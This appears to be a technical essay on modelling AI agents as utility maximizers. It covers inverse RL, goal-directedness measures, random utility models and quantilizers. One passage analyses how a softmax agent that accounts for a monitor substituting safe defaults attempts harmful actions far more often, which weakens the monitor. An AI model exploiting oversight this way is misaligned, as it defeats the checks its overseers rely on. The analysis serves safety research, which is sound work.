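An AI agent usually makes a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below one. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A policy is soft-optimal if it maximizes expected discounted reward plus τ times the entropy of its choices at every step, which extends the previous section's entropy bonus to many decisions. A soft-optimal policy chooses by softmax over the long-run values of the actions.

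Now take any policy that gives every action some chance, and let the reward be r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s). If the agent follows some policy ρ, its expected reward plus entropy bonus in state s is

Σ ρ(a|s) τ ln π(a|s) + τH(ρ) = −τ Σ ρ(a|s) ln(ρ(a|s)/π(a|s)).

As in the earlier entropy argument, the sum on the right is zero when ρ equals π and positive otherwise. The original policy therefore scores exactly zero at every step and any other policy scores less wherever it differs. So every such policy is soft-optimal for the logarithm of its own probabilities, whatever the environment does. (Without the entropy bonus there is an even cheaper construction, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal.)

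Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found all the other rewards that work too. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. For a given environment, discount factor and temperature, the rewards that fit a policy are exactly

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free.

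These free numbers can change which actions appear to be rewarded. Suppose a cleaning robot moves between a kitchen and a hall, and at each step it flips a fair coin to decide whether to stay or move. Let τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. With v = 0, every action has a reward of −0.69, and the robot looks indifferent. With v equal to 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the reward is 9.31 for leaving the kitchen, 0.31 for staying there, −9.69 for entering the kitchen from the hall, and −0.69 for staying in the hall. The robot now seems to receive a large reward for leaving the kitchen and a large penalty for entering it. But being in the kitchen has a value of 10 because of the later reward for leaving, and this value offsets the differences in immediate reward, so a fair coin is again the best policy.

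Later work has extended this result without removing the ambiguity. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for continuous states and then select one reward by a least-squares rule, which they describe as an additional criterion. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for general state and action spaces, again with the environment held fixed. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that replacing entropy with other bonuses for randomness still allows the inversion but recovers a different reward from the same policy. An analyst who reports a single reward for a random policy has therefore chosen at least a bonus for randomness and a rule for selecting among rewards, and the behaviour determines neither.

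### Every language model is soft-optimal for something

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that the scores a language model feeds into softmax are always the long-run values of a soft-optimal agent for some reward. In their setup, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, or fragment of text, which is added to the text to form the new state.

The reward can be found by working backwards from the model's scores. Leaving aside a term for a reference model, a token's reward is its score minus the log-sum of the scores that follow it. If the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", with scores of 2 and 0 at τ = 1, and the log-sums of the next scores are 5 after "yes" and 1 after "no", then the reward is −3 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The model still writes "yes" 88 percent of the time, because the continuation is worth more. Adding 10 to every score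 that follows "yes" doesn't change the probability of any text, but it lowers the reward for "yes" to −13 and raises the reward for each token that can come next by 10. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

Nothing in this argument requires training. A network with random weights writes gibberish, and there is a reward for which that gibberish is soft-optimal.

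The result still has practical uses. Rafailov and colleagues use it to interpret the token probabilities of a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization as rewards for single tokens. This method trains a model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, train a model so that its implied values match separate estimates of how promising each step of a solution is. Three rounds of this training raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 74.6 to 80.6 percent. The model was already soft-optimal for some reward before this training, and the new information came from the problems' correct answers, which were used to make the estimates.

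### Utility over whole histories

Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how to construct a utility function that fits any agent that does not randomize. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of actions generated at random. All three are expected-utility maximizers in this sense, and nobody can exploit them. If a programmer fixes a softmax agent's random numbers in advance, that agent also follows such a table.

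Shah disputes the argument that very capable agents are dangerous because they will look like expected-utility maximizers, and maximizing even a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If a utility function assigns 1 or 0 to each history, a slight error might assign 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, which would do little harm. The danger comes from utility functions that are wrong about something broad, such as what people value. Knowing only that some utility function fits an agent therefore gives no reason to call the agent dangerous.

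Defenders of coherence arguments reply that they never meant utilities of this kind. Suppose a hospital administrator pays $1 million to save one life and refuses to pay $100,000 to save another. Shah's construction assigns both decisions a utility of 1, yet the hospital could save more lives with the same money. This criticism has content because we specify the outcome, lives, and the resource, money, before looking at the decisions. Similarly, someone who thinks that a bacterium approximates a maximizer and a rock does not has to specify what the bacterium obtains and what it gives up.

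This reply seems right, but it makes the coherence argument depend on an extra premise, that the AI cares about outcomes such as lives or money. Someone has to show this, because intelligence alone no longer implies anything about an AI's goals. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility will depend only on the state of the world at a given time, but does expect goal-directed behaviour from most agents that maximize a utility function written explicitly into them. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, which rules out a list with an entry for every possible history.

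### Limiting what utility may depend on

One way to restore empirical content is to require that the reward stay the same when the environment changes. Suppose the kitchen door jams, so that the robot's attempts to leave the kitchen fail. The two sets of rewards, which no amount of earlier data could separate, now predict different behavior. If every action has the same reward, the robot should keep flipping a fair coin. Under the second set, the reward for trying to leave is still 9 higher than the reward for staying, and the robot no longer loses the kitchen by trying, so it should try to leave 99.99 percent of the time.

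Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent acts in two environments, or with two discount factors, that differ enough in how actions lead to future states, then either only one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant, or no reward does. The claim that an agent maximizes some fixed reward therefore has content, because it can be false.

Another way is to let the reward depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if a system of equations has a solution, and the system has one equation for every state and action but only one unknown per state. For the robot, with the door working again, the equations require the odds of going to the kitchen next to be the same from both rooms. A robot that heads for the kitchen 90 percent of the time from either room meets this condition, and at τ = 1 the kitchen's reward must exceed the hall's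 by 2.44. If a restless robot instead switches rooms 90 percent of the time, the odds differ between rooms, so no reward for being in one room or the other can explain its behavior at any temperature.

Even this restriction depends on what counts as a state. If the state also records whether the robot has just moved, a reward of 2.44 for having just moved reproduces the restless robot's behavior exactly. For a language model, the restriction rules nothing out. Its state is the text so far, which includes every token it has chosen, so a reward on texts can reproduce any set of positive token probabilities.

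### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. To measure goal-directedness, the analyst first chooses which variables utility may depend on, and can leave out the agent's own actions to avoid the trivial fit. For a given utility function, the analyst then finds the softmax policy that best predicts the agent across all temperatures, including negative ones, which favour low utility. The score is the average log probability of the agent's actions under this policy, minus the average under uniform guessing.

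Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse can see the cheese and walks towards it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1, so softmax with temperature τ matches the mouse's behavior when exp(2/τ) = 4, or τ ≈ 1.44. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing uniformly gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

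Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting temperature doubles too. A mouse that walks away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note, however, that one could make such scores negative.

A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so no utility function over cheese predicts its movements better than guessing, and its score is 0. If utility could depend on the direction of movement, the same mouse would score the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues similarly conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful.

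They also tried the measure on a small grid with a goal, a cliff and gusts of wind. As policies became more random, the score fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying to reach the goal. But when they searched over utility functions instead of supplying one, the score stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. A high score from such a search shows that some goal predicts the behaviour, but not necessarily the goal that produced it.

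A low score on this measure can also reflect inability rather than lack of interest. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time might want it badly but see poorly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use of those abilities. In a block-stacking task, a model that measures the blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds the best tower its measurements permit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that as grids grew larger and more cluttered, a language-model agent whose task was to reach a goal took the best action less often and chose more randomly. The task itself hadn't changed, so the extra randomness is poor evidence that the agent cared less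 about reaching the goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) denies that any objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In one example, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse in this grid a score of 0, which Rajcic and Søgaard say cannot show that a mouse has no interest in cheese. That seems acceptable for a measure of evidence, since a mouse's behavior in such a grid provides no evidence either way. In another example, the best moves of two mice depend on each other, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

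Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each description can lead to a different score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. That is fair, but the fit can still be informative. An analyst who chooses the variables before seeing the behaviour, and chooses them because they matter for safety, can get a result that the choice didn't guarantee.

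### The same risk under every description

Suppose an agent has a million possible actions. One of them is harmful, but the utility function overlooks the harm and puts this action 20 units above all the others, which are tied. Softmax chooses it with probability

exp(20/τ) / (exp(20/τ) + 999,999).

This probability is 0.998 at τ = 1 and 0.022 at τ = 2. It falls to one half at a temperature of about 1.45, so a fairly small error in the temperature can make a rare disaster likely. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.01 samples evenly from the top ten thousand actions and chooses the harmful one with probability 0.0001. Over a hundred independent choices, the softmax agent at τ = 2 takes the harmful action at least once with probability 0.89, and the quantilizer does so with probability 0.01.

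All of these agents maximize something. The softmax agents maximize utility plus Gumbel shocks, or expected utility plus an entropy bonus, or the logarithm of their own probabilities plus the same bonus. The quantilizer maximizes a random utility that ranks one of the top ten thousand actions first, each with equal probability. Switching descriptions can't make an agent safer, because each description is built to reproduce the agent's probabilities, including the probability of harm.

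A high goal-directedness score would not show whether the agent's choices are harmful either. The score depends on how well utility predicts the choices, not on how they affect anyone, so the softmax agent at τ = 1 would get the same score if the action with the extra 20 units were harmless.

The size of the menu also matters. If engineers shorten it to a thousand actions and keep the harmful one, the softmax agent at τ = 2, with the same utilities, chooses the harmful action with probability 0.957. The quantilizer becomes more dangerous too, because a uniform base distribution now gives the harmful action probability 0.001, and sampling from the top hundredth raises this to 0.1.

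## Which random behaviour does a fixed random utility model rule out?

A random utility model that uses the same distribution of utilities for every menu makes testable predictions. These predictions depend only on the order of the utilities. For example, utilities of 5, 2 and 1 lead to the same choices from every menu as utilities of 9, 8 and 0. With finitely many options and no ties, an analyst can therefore replace the distribution of utilities with a probability for each possible ranking. On each occasion, the agent draws a ranking and chooses the highest-ranked option available. Saito (2017), in *Axiomatizations of the Mixed Logit Model*, credits Block and Marschak with showing that the two descriptions are equivalent.

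### Regularity

Suppose menu B contains everything on menu A and some further options, and x is on both. Any ranking that puts x above everything else in B also puts it above everything else in A. The rankings that make x win on B are therefore among those that make it win on A, and so

p(x, B) ≤ p(x, A).

A fixed random utility model rules out any behaviour that violates regularity, the condition that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The person from the previous section whose probability of choosing tea jumps from 10 to 90 percent once water is available violates regularity, so no fixed random utility model fits that person. The tea drinker whose probability of choosing tea falls from 70 to 50 percent when water is added violates Luce's axiom but not regularity.

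For safety testing, regularity means that results on small menus set limits for larger ones. If an agent picks a harmful action over a good one in 0.7 percent of choices, it will pick that action in at most 0.7 percent of choices from any larger menu that contains both. But the limit applies to each harmful action separately. With a thousand harmful actions on the menu, the agent could pick each one less than 0.7 percent of the time and still pick a harmful action most of the time, as in the earlier softmax example.

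### The Block–Marschak inequalities

Block and Marschak found stronger conditions by combining several menus at once. For an option x on menu A, define

BM(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| p(x, B),

where the sum runs over every menu B that contains A, and |B∖A| is the number of options that B adds. With three options a, b and c, this gives

BM(a, {a, b, c}) = p(a, {a, b, c}),

BM(a, {a, b}) = p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, b, c}),

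BM(a, {a}) = 1 − p(a, {a, b}) − p(a, {a, c}) + p(a, {a, b, c}).

The top line is the probability that a ranks first. The middle line is the probability that a beats b but loses to c, which happens only under the ranking c, a, b. The bottom line is the probability that a ranks last. In general, BM(x, A) is the probability that x beats everything else in A and loses to everything outside A. A probability can't be negative, so every random utility model satisfies BM(x, A) ≥ 0 for every option x in every menu A.

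Suppose the milder tea drinker also picks tea over water 60 percent of the time and coffee over water half the time. This person picks tea, coffee and water from the full menu with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The ranking water-tea-coffee has probability 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Similar subtractions give 0.3 for tea-coffee-water, 0.2 for tea-water-coffee, and 0.1 for each of the other three rankings. These probabilities sum to one and reproduce every choice, so a fixed random utility model fits this person even though softmax with fixed utilities does not.

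With three options and data on every menu, the inequalities follow from regularity. With four options, they are stricter than regularity. Suppose an agent chooses a from {a, b} half the time. Adding c or d alone doesn't change this probability, but adding both cuts it to a quarter. The probability of a never rises as options are added, so this doesn't violate regularity. Yet BM(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which violates the inequality. In a random utility model, if adding c alone doesn't lower the probability of a, then c never ranks above a when a ranks above b. The same holds for d, so adding both can't lower the probability of a either.

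Falmagne proved in 1978 that the inequalities are also sufficient, and Barberá and Pattanaik gave another proof in 1986. The theorem, as stated in *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), is that a stochastic choice function comes from a random utility model if and only if BM(x, A) ≥ 0 for every x and A.

A later proof by Fiorini makes the theorem easier to picture, as traffic through a road network whose junctions are the menus. For each option x in a menu A, a road leads from A to the menu without x and carries an amount of traffic equal to BM(x, A). One unit of traffic enters at the full menu. Because the choice probabilities on each menu sum to one, the traffic into every junction equals the traffic out. If no road carries a negative amount, the traffic can be split into routes from the full menu to the empty one. The order in which a route removes the options is a ranking, with the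 first option removed at the top, and the route's share of the traffic is that ranking's probability.

Choice probabilities don't always determine the rankings behind them. An agent that uses the rankings abcd and badc half the time each has the same choice probabilities as one that uses abdc and bacd half the time each. All four rankings put a and b above c and d, and the choice probabilities don't show which order of a and b goes with which order of c and d. An engineer could therefore confirm that some mixture of rankings fits an AI's choices and still not know which rankings the AI uses.

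### Mixtures of rankings

Falmagne's theorem needs choice probabilities from every menu. McFadden and Richter found a condition that works with whatever menus an observer has data for. It applies to every finite list of choices, such as "a from {a, b}", with repeats allowed. The probabilities of the choices on the list must not add up to more than the largest number of those choices that are consistent with a single ranking.

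*Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border, 2007) applies this to an agent that chooses only between pairs. It picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability α. A ranking can be consistent with at most two of these choices, since all three together would put x above itself. The axiom therefore requires 3α ≤ 2. The same argument with the choices reversed gives 3(1 − α) ≤ 2, so α must lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

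A random utility model exists for any α in that range. Border gives the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy probability α − 1/3 each, and their three reversals probability 2/3 − α each. At α = 2/3 the agent resembles a committee of three people with the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, in which a majority prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. An agent with α = 3/4 can't violate regularity, because none of the three menus contains another, but it still has no random utility model. Softmax allows only α = 1/2, because its odds of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x must multiply to one.

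For an agent that never randomizes, Border shows that the axiom reduces to the ordinary ban on preferences that run in a circle.

*Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019) gives a one-paragraph geometric proof that the axiom is sufficient. An agent's choice probabilities from all observed menus can be written as one list of numbers. A fixed ranking produces a list of zeros and ones, and a random utility model produces a weighted average of such lists. These averages form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the lists from fixed rankings. If an agent's list lies outside the solid, some flat surface separates the two, which means the entries can be weighted so that the agent's total exceeds the total of every ranking.

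These weights may be negative or fractional. Adding the same large enough number to every weight removes the negatives, and it raises all the totals equally because the probabilities on each menu sum to one. Adjusting the weights slightly and multiplying them all by a common number then makes them whole. Each weight is now the number of times a choice appears on McFadden and Richter's list, so the agent outside the solid violates their axiom.

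### How hard the test is

Given this geometry, we can test the model directly by searching for a mixture of rankings that reproduces the data. Border describes how to do this with linear programming, but the calculation has one unknown for every ranking. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. McFadden warned in 1976 that verifying sufficiency becomes intractable for more than a few objects.

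There are fewer Block–Marschak inequalities, 5,120 for ten options, but checking them all requires data from all 1,013 menus with at least two options. For twenty options there are about ten million inequalities and a million menus. Refuting the model can take much less data than confirming it, because one reliable violation of regularity is enough and involves only two menus.

Missing menus leave fewer conditions to check, but can make the remaining ones hard to find. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023) report in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* that, for data from pairs alone, researchers had sought a complete list of conditions without redundancies since the 1980s and had not found one. Stoye notes that for up to five options, it is enough to check triangle inequalities of the kind that rule out α = 3/4. With more options, deriving the full list from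 the rankings is in general computationally prohibitive.

Kono and colleagues consider data with missing options, such as when an analyst knows how many commuters take the bus or the train but can't tell walkers from drivers. The analyst can calculate only some of the Block–Marschak expressions, and these could all be nonnegative even though no random utility model fits. In the road network, the traffic into certain groups of menus is observed, but some of the traffic out is not. The observed traffic out must not exceed the traffic in, or the unobserved roads would have to carry a negative amount. The usual practice of merging walking and driving into one "outside option" ignores these extra conditions.

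Merging alternatives into one category can also make consistent choosers look inconsistent. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, study outside options whose contents vary from menu to menu. Suppose every shopper ranks omelettes above corn flakes, corn flakes above pancakes, and pancakes above a new cereal. In shops where corn flakes are the only cereal, 80 percent of shoppers could have an omelette instead and the rest could have only pancakes, so 20 percent choose corn flakes. In shops that also sell the new cereal, only 40 percent could have an omelette, so 60 percent choose corn flakes. If an analyst records omelettes and pancakes together as "other breakfast", adding the new cereal appears to triple the share of corn flakes and violate regularity, even though every shopper follows the same fixed ranking.

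Liao and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the mix of contents is the same on every menu, or if everyone ranks the merged options next to each other. The same caution applies when an engineer records some of an AI's actions only as "other".

### Red bus and blue bus

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which softmax requires, is a much stronger condition than any of these. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960, and *Debreu’s choice model* gives the objection in its best-known form. A commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus with equal probability. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. The commuter should still drive with probability 1/2 and take each bus with probability 1/4. Softmax must keep the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it lowers the probability of driving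 to 1/3 and gives each bus 1/3.

A random utility model can describe this commuter. The ranking puts the car above both buses half the time and below both half the time, with either order of the buses equally likely. The car's probability stays at 1/2 and the blue bus's falls to 1/4, as regularity allows.

Changing the shape of the shock distribution doesn't correct softmax's prediction here. McFadden makes this point about every model that reduces an option to a single average utility and ignores how similar the options are. If the shocks are independent and identically distributed, an even split on every pair means the three base utilities must be equal, so each option must be chosen a third of the time. To avoid this result, the model needs positively correlated shocks for the two buses.

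Letting the base utilities vary between occasions has this effect. If both buses are ten units better than the car on half the occasions and ten units worse on the rest, softmax at τ = 1 gives the car a probability of almost exactly 1/2 and each bus almost exactly 1/4. Saito proves that a mixture of softmax rules can exactly match a stochastic choice function if and only if every Block–Marschak expression is strictly positive. The milder tea drinker meets this condition. The bus commuter's probabilities make some of the expressions zero, so mixtures can get arbitrarily close to those probabilities but cannot match them exactly.

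In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) repair softmax by having the agent choose an attribute before it chooses an option. If "bus" has weight 3 and "train" has weight 2, the agent chooses a bus with probability 0.6, however many colours of bus are available, and then picks among the buses. Gul and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind is a random utility model and that such rules can approximate any random utility model.

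Duplicates matter for safety because designers decide how finely to divide an agent's options. If the thousand harmful actions in the earlier example were one harmful email with a thousand subject lines, an agent that first decided whether to send the email could keep the total probability of harm at 0.7 percent. Softmax over the full list gives each subject line its own share of the probability, so the total rises with the number of subject lines.

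### Choice rules that fit the model

You can show that a choice rule is a random utility model by describing a random ranking that reproduces the rule on every menu.

We can generate softmax choice by drawing one Gumbel shock for every option that could ever appear, adding the shocks to the base utilities, and ranking the options by their totals. On every menu, each available option then ranks highest with its softmax probability. This works only if the base utilities and the temperature stay the same across menus. If adding a third option with utility 0 to a menu with utilities 1 and 0 lowered the agent's temperature from τ = 1 to τ = 0.1, the probability of choosing the better option would rise from 73.1 to 99.99 percent, which would violate regularity.

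Many learning systems take the best option except when they occasionally explore, with probability ε, by choosing uniformly from the menu. For any fixed ε, this rule is a random utility model because it is a mixture of rankings. With probability 1 − ε, the system ranks the options by utility. With probability ε, it puts all the options in a random order, which gives each option on the menu an equal chance of ranking highest. The Block–Marschak expressions lead to the same conclusion. *Irrational Random Utility Models* shows that the expressions for a mixture of two rules are the weighted averages of the expressions for each. Both rules here have nonnegative expressions, so the mixture does too.

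But exploration breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. At ε = 0.1, the agent picks the better of two options with odds of 19 to 1. Adding a third option that is worse than both raises the odds between the original two to 28 to 1. So an AI's choices can fit a random utility model without following the softmax rule.

Another rule chooses uniformly among the available options whose utility exceeds a fixed threshold, and takes the best available option if none does. A random utility model can produce this rule by ranking all the options above the threshold in uniformly random order, with the rest below them in order of utility. The highest-ranked available option is then a uniform draw from those above the threshold, whenever there are any. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, reach the same conclusion for an agent that looks through options in random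 order and stops at the first that is good enough, provided the distribution of search orders is the same for every menu.

### Why the quantilizer fails

A quantilizer also chooses among good options at random, but which options count as good can depend on what else is available. Suppose a quantilizer has q = 1/2 and a uniform base distribution over whatever menu it faces, and that a, b, c and d are ordered from best to worst. From {a, b}, the top half contains only a, so the agent never picks b. From {a, b, c, d}, the top half contains a and b, so the agent picks b half the time. Adding c and d, which are both worse than b, raises the probability of choosing b from 0 to 1/2. This violates regularity, so no fixed random utility model can reproduce the behaviour.

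A similar example exists for every q below one. If a menu has n options and n(1 − q) ≥ 1, its worst option lies entirely outside the top fraction q, so the agent never picks it. Adding enough options that are even worse brings that option into the top fraction and makes its probability positive.

Human choices sometimes show a related pattern called the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. In *Adaptive stochastic search*, Aguiar and Kimya (2019) obtain this effect from an agent that searches at random for a good enough option, with a threshold that depends on the menu. The quantilizer's threshold also depends on the menu. In the example above, b falls below it when the only alternative is a but meets it once c and d are added.

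A defender of quantilizers can reply that the base distribution is part of the decision problem. If it describes what a human would do, a human with four options is in a different situation from a human with two, and there is no reason to expect the two sets of probabilities to be consistent with each other.

This seems a good defence of the quantilizer as a design. Taylor's guarantee limits each action's probability to its base probability divided by q, on each menu separately. In the example, b's base probability is 1/2 on the small menu and 1/4 on the large one, so the limits are 1 and 1/2, and the agent stays within both. The guarantee does not depend on regularity, which softmax satisfies without offering any such guarantee.

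But the reply doesn't make the quantilizer a random utility model, because it only explains why the distribution of utilities changes with the menu, and the model requires that distribution to stay fixed. If the defender also treats "b from two options" and "b from four options" as different options, no two menus have anything in common and every random policy fits, which is the trivial result described in the previous section. The practical problem also remains, because an engineer who tested this quantilizer on {a, b} a million times would never see it choose b, and could not conclude anything about how often it would choose b from a longer menu.

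Designers who want regularity can fix the cutoff in advance. They take one base distribution over all the actions that could ever be available, find the utility level that separates its top fraction q, and use that level for every menu. With a uniform base distribution over a, b, c and d and q = 1/2, the acceptable actions are always a and b, so the agent now picks b half the time whether the menu is {a, b} or all four actions. This is the fixed-threshold rule, which is a random utility model. If the base distribution isn't uniform, ranking the acceptable actions by the logarithm of their base probability plus a Gumbel shock, with τ = 1, makes the agent choose among them in proportion to their base probabilities on every menu.

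The fixed cutoff gives up part of Taylor's guarantee in return. On the menu {b, c, d}, only b is acceptable, so the agent always picks it. A uniform base distribution over this menu would give b a probability of 1/3, so Taylor's limit at q = 1/2 would be 2/3. If b is harmful in a way the utility function leaves out, the ordinary quantilizer still avoids it a third of the time, but the fixed-cutoff version never does. On {c, d}, neither action is acceptable, so the designers have to decide whether the agent should take c anyway or do nothing.

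## Does softmax choice remain expected-utility maximization when outcomes are uncertain?

The tests in the previous section depend only on how an agent ranks its options. When an option is a lottery (a gamble with known probabilities), expected-utility theory also requires that the utilities of the outcomes determine the utility of the lottery. An agent's choices can therefore fit a random utility model even if the agent does not maximize expected utility. For softmax, the answer depends on whether the shocks apply to actions or to outcomes.

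### Shocks to actions and shocks to outcomes

Suppose outcome A has base utility 1, outcome B has base utility 0, and lottery L gives each with probability one half, so L's expected utility is 0.5. The usual way to apply softmax is to add an independent Gumbel shock to each option's expected utility. These are action shocks, because taking L has its own shock, unrelated to the shocks for taking A or B. At τ = 1, the agent chooses A, L and B with probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

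Outcome shocks change the utilities of A and B, and the agent calculates L's utility from those changed utilities. If the shocks are 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B, then A is worth 1.2, B is worth 1.5, and L is worth their average, 1.35. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so L is never strictly best. It ties for best only if A and B are exactly equal, which has probability zero. The agent therefore chooses A with probability 0.731, B with probability 0.269, and L with probability zero.

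The two kinds of shock also give different choice probabilities when the menu contains only L and B. With action shocks, the agent chooses L with probability 0.622, because the gap in expected utility is only 0.5. With outcome shocks, L beats B whenever A beats B, so the agent chooses L with probability 0.731.

Adding L to a menu of A and B gives an agent that can randomize no new outcomes, since it could already toss a coin between them. Yet adding L lowers the chance of ending up with A from 73.1 to 66.0 percent under action shocks, while leaving it unchanged under outcome shocks.

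### The axioms of random expected utility

In *Random Expected Utility* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer studied agents that draw a utility function over outcomes and then choose the lottery with the highest expected utility under it. They proved that a stochastic choice function over lotteries has this form if and only if it meets four conditions. These include regularity, from the previous section, and a technical requirement that choice probabilities change continuously as lotteries are mixed.

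The third condition, extremeness, says that the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. With three possible outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle, and an expected-utility maximizer's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. The agent chooses a lottery on the highest-utility line that touches the shape the menu spans. That line touches the shape at a single corner unless it runs along an edge, and the model gives such ties probability zero.

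The fourth condition, linearity, is a random version of the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. It requires

p(x, D) = p(λx + (1 − λ)z, λD + (1 − λ)z),

where D is a menu, z is any lottery, λ is between 0 and 1, and the menu on the right replaces every option in D with a λ chance of that option and otherwise z. Since z is the same whatever the agent picks, it shouldn't affect the choice.

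Softmax over expected utilities satisfies regularity and continuity but violates the other two conditions. Mixing each option in the menu {A, B} equally with B produces the menu {L, B}, where L is an even chance of A or B. Softmax then chooses the better option 62.2 percent of the time instead of 73.1 percent. In general, mixing multiplies every gap in expected utility by λ, the weight on the original options. This has the same effect on softmax as raising the temperature from τ to τ/λ.

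This could undermine a safety measure. Suppose a monitor intercepts 99 percent of an AI's actions, harmful or not, and substitutes a safe default. Without the monitor, the earlier softmax agent picks a harmful action five units worse than the good one 0.67 percent of the time. If the AI takes the monitor into account, the gap in expected utility shrinks to 0.05, and the AI attempts the harmful action 48.8 percent of the time. One attempt in a hundred gets through, so harm occurs in 0.49 percent of cases, only about a quarter less often than without the monitor. With outcome shocks, the AI would attempt the harmful action as rarely as without the monitor, and the monitor would reduce harm a hundredfold.

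Other shock distributions don't solve the problem. In an example from Echenique and Tserenjigmid's *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), an agent chooses between $10 for sure and a 90 percent chance of $30, with expected utilities of 8 and 10.8. The shocks to these utilities are uniform between −1 and 1, too small to close the gap, so the agent never takes the $10. If each option's chance of paying is cut to a quarter of its original value, the gap shrinks to 0.7, and the agent chooses the chance of $10 in 21 percent of cases. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that linearity fails for any rule in which the probability of choosing one lottery over another depends only on their expected utilities and increases with the expected utility of the first.

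Their theorem also covers choice with probabilities proportional to expected utility itself. If two lotteries have expected utilities of 2 and 1, halving the chance of winning in both leaves the odds of choosing the first over the second at 2 to 1, provided that winning nothing has utility 0. But mixing each lottery equally with a prize of utility 2 gives expected utilities of 2 and 1.5, and the odds fall to 4 to 3.

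### A utility on acts

A softmax agent choosing among gambles still maximizes the sum of expected utility and a random shock, but its ranking of the gambles may not fit expected-utility maximization. Suppose outcome A has utility 1, outcome B has utility 0, and L is a fair coin flip between them, with expected utility 0.5. If the shocks to A, L and B are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.1, the totals are 1.2, 1.4 and −0.1, so the agent ranks L above both A and B. No utility function on the two outcomes can produce that ranking, because the expected utility of L is always the average of the utilities of A and B.

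Even when L comes second, its total almost never equals the average of the other two. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that under action shocks the utility the agent draws has the expected-utility form with probability zero, whereas under random expected utility it always has that form. So softmax over gambles maximizes a utility that values acts themselves as well as what they lead to. For example, if two buttons start the same lottery, the agent strictly prefers one of them on every draw.

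### Do people choose mixtures?

People often choose mixtures when experimenters allow it, which seems to count against extremeness. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) asked 900 people to divide probability between two lotteries, or to skip the question and accept a lottery chosen for them. About half of those who answered gave both lotteries some probability. Adeney then let people divide probability between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had just made.

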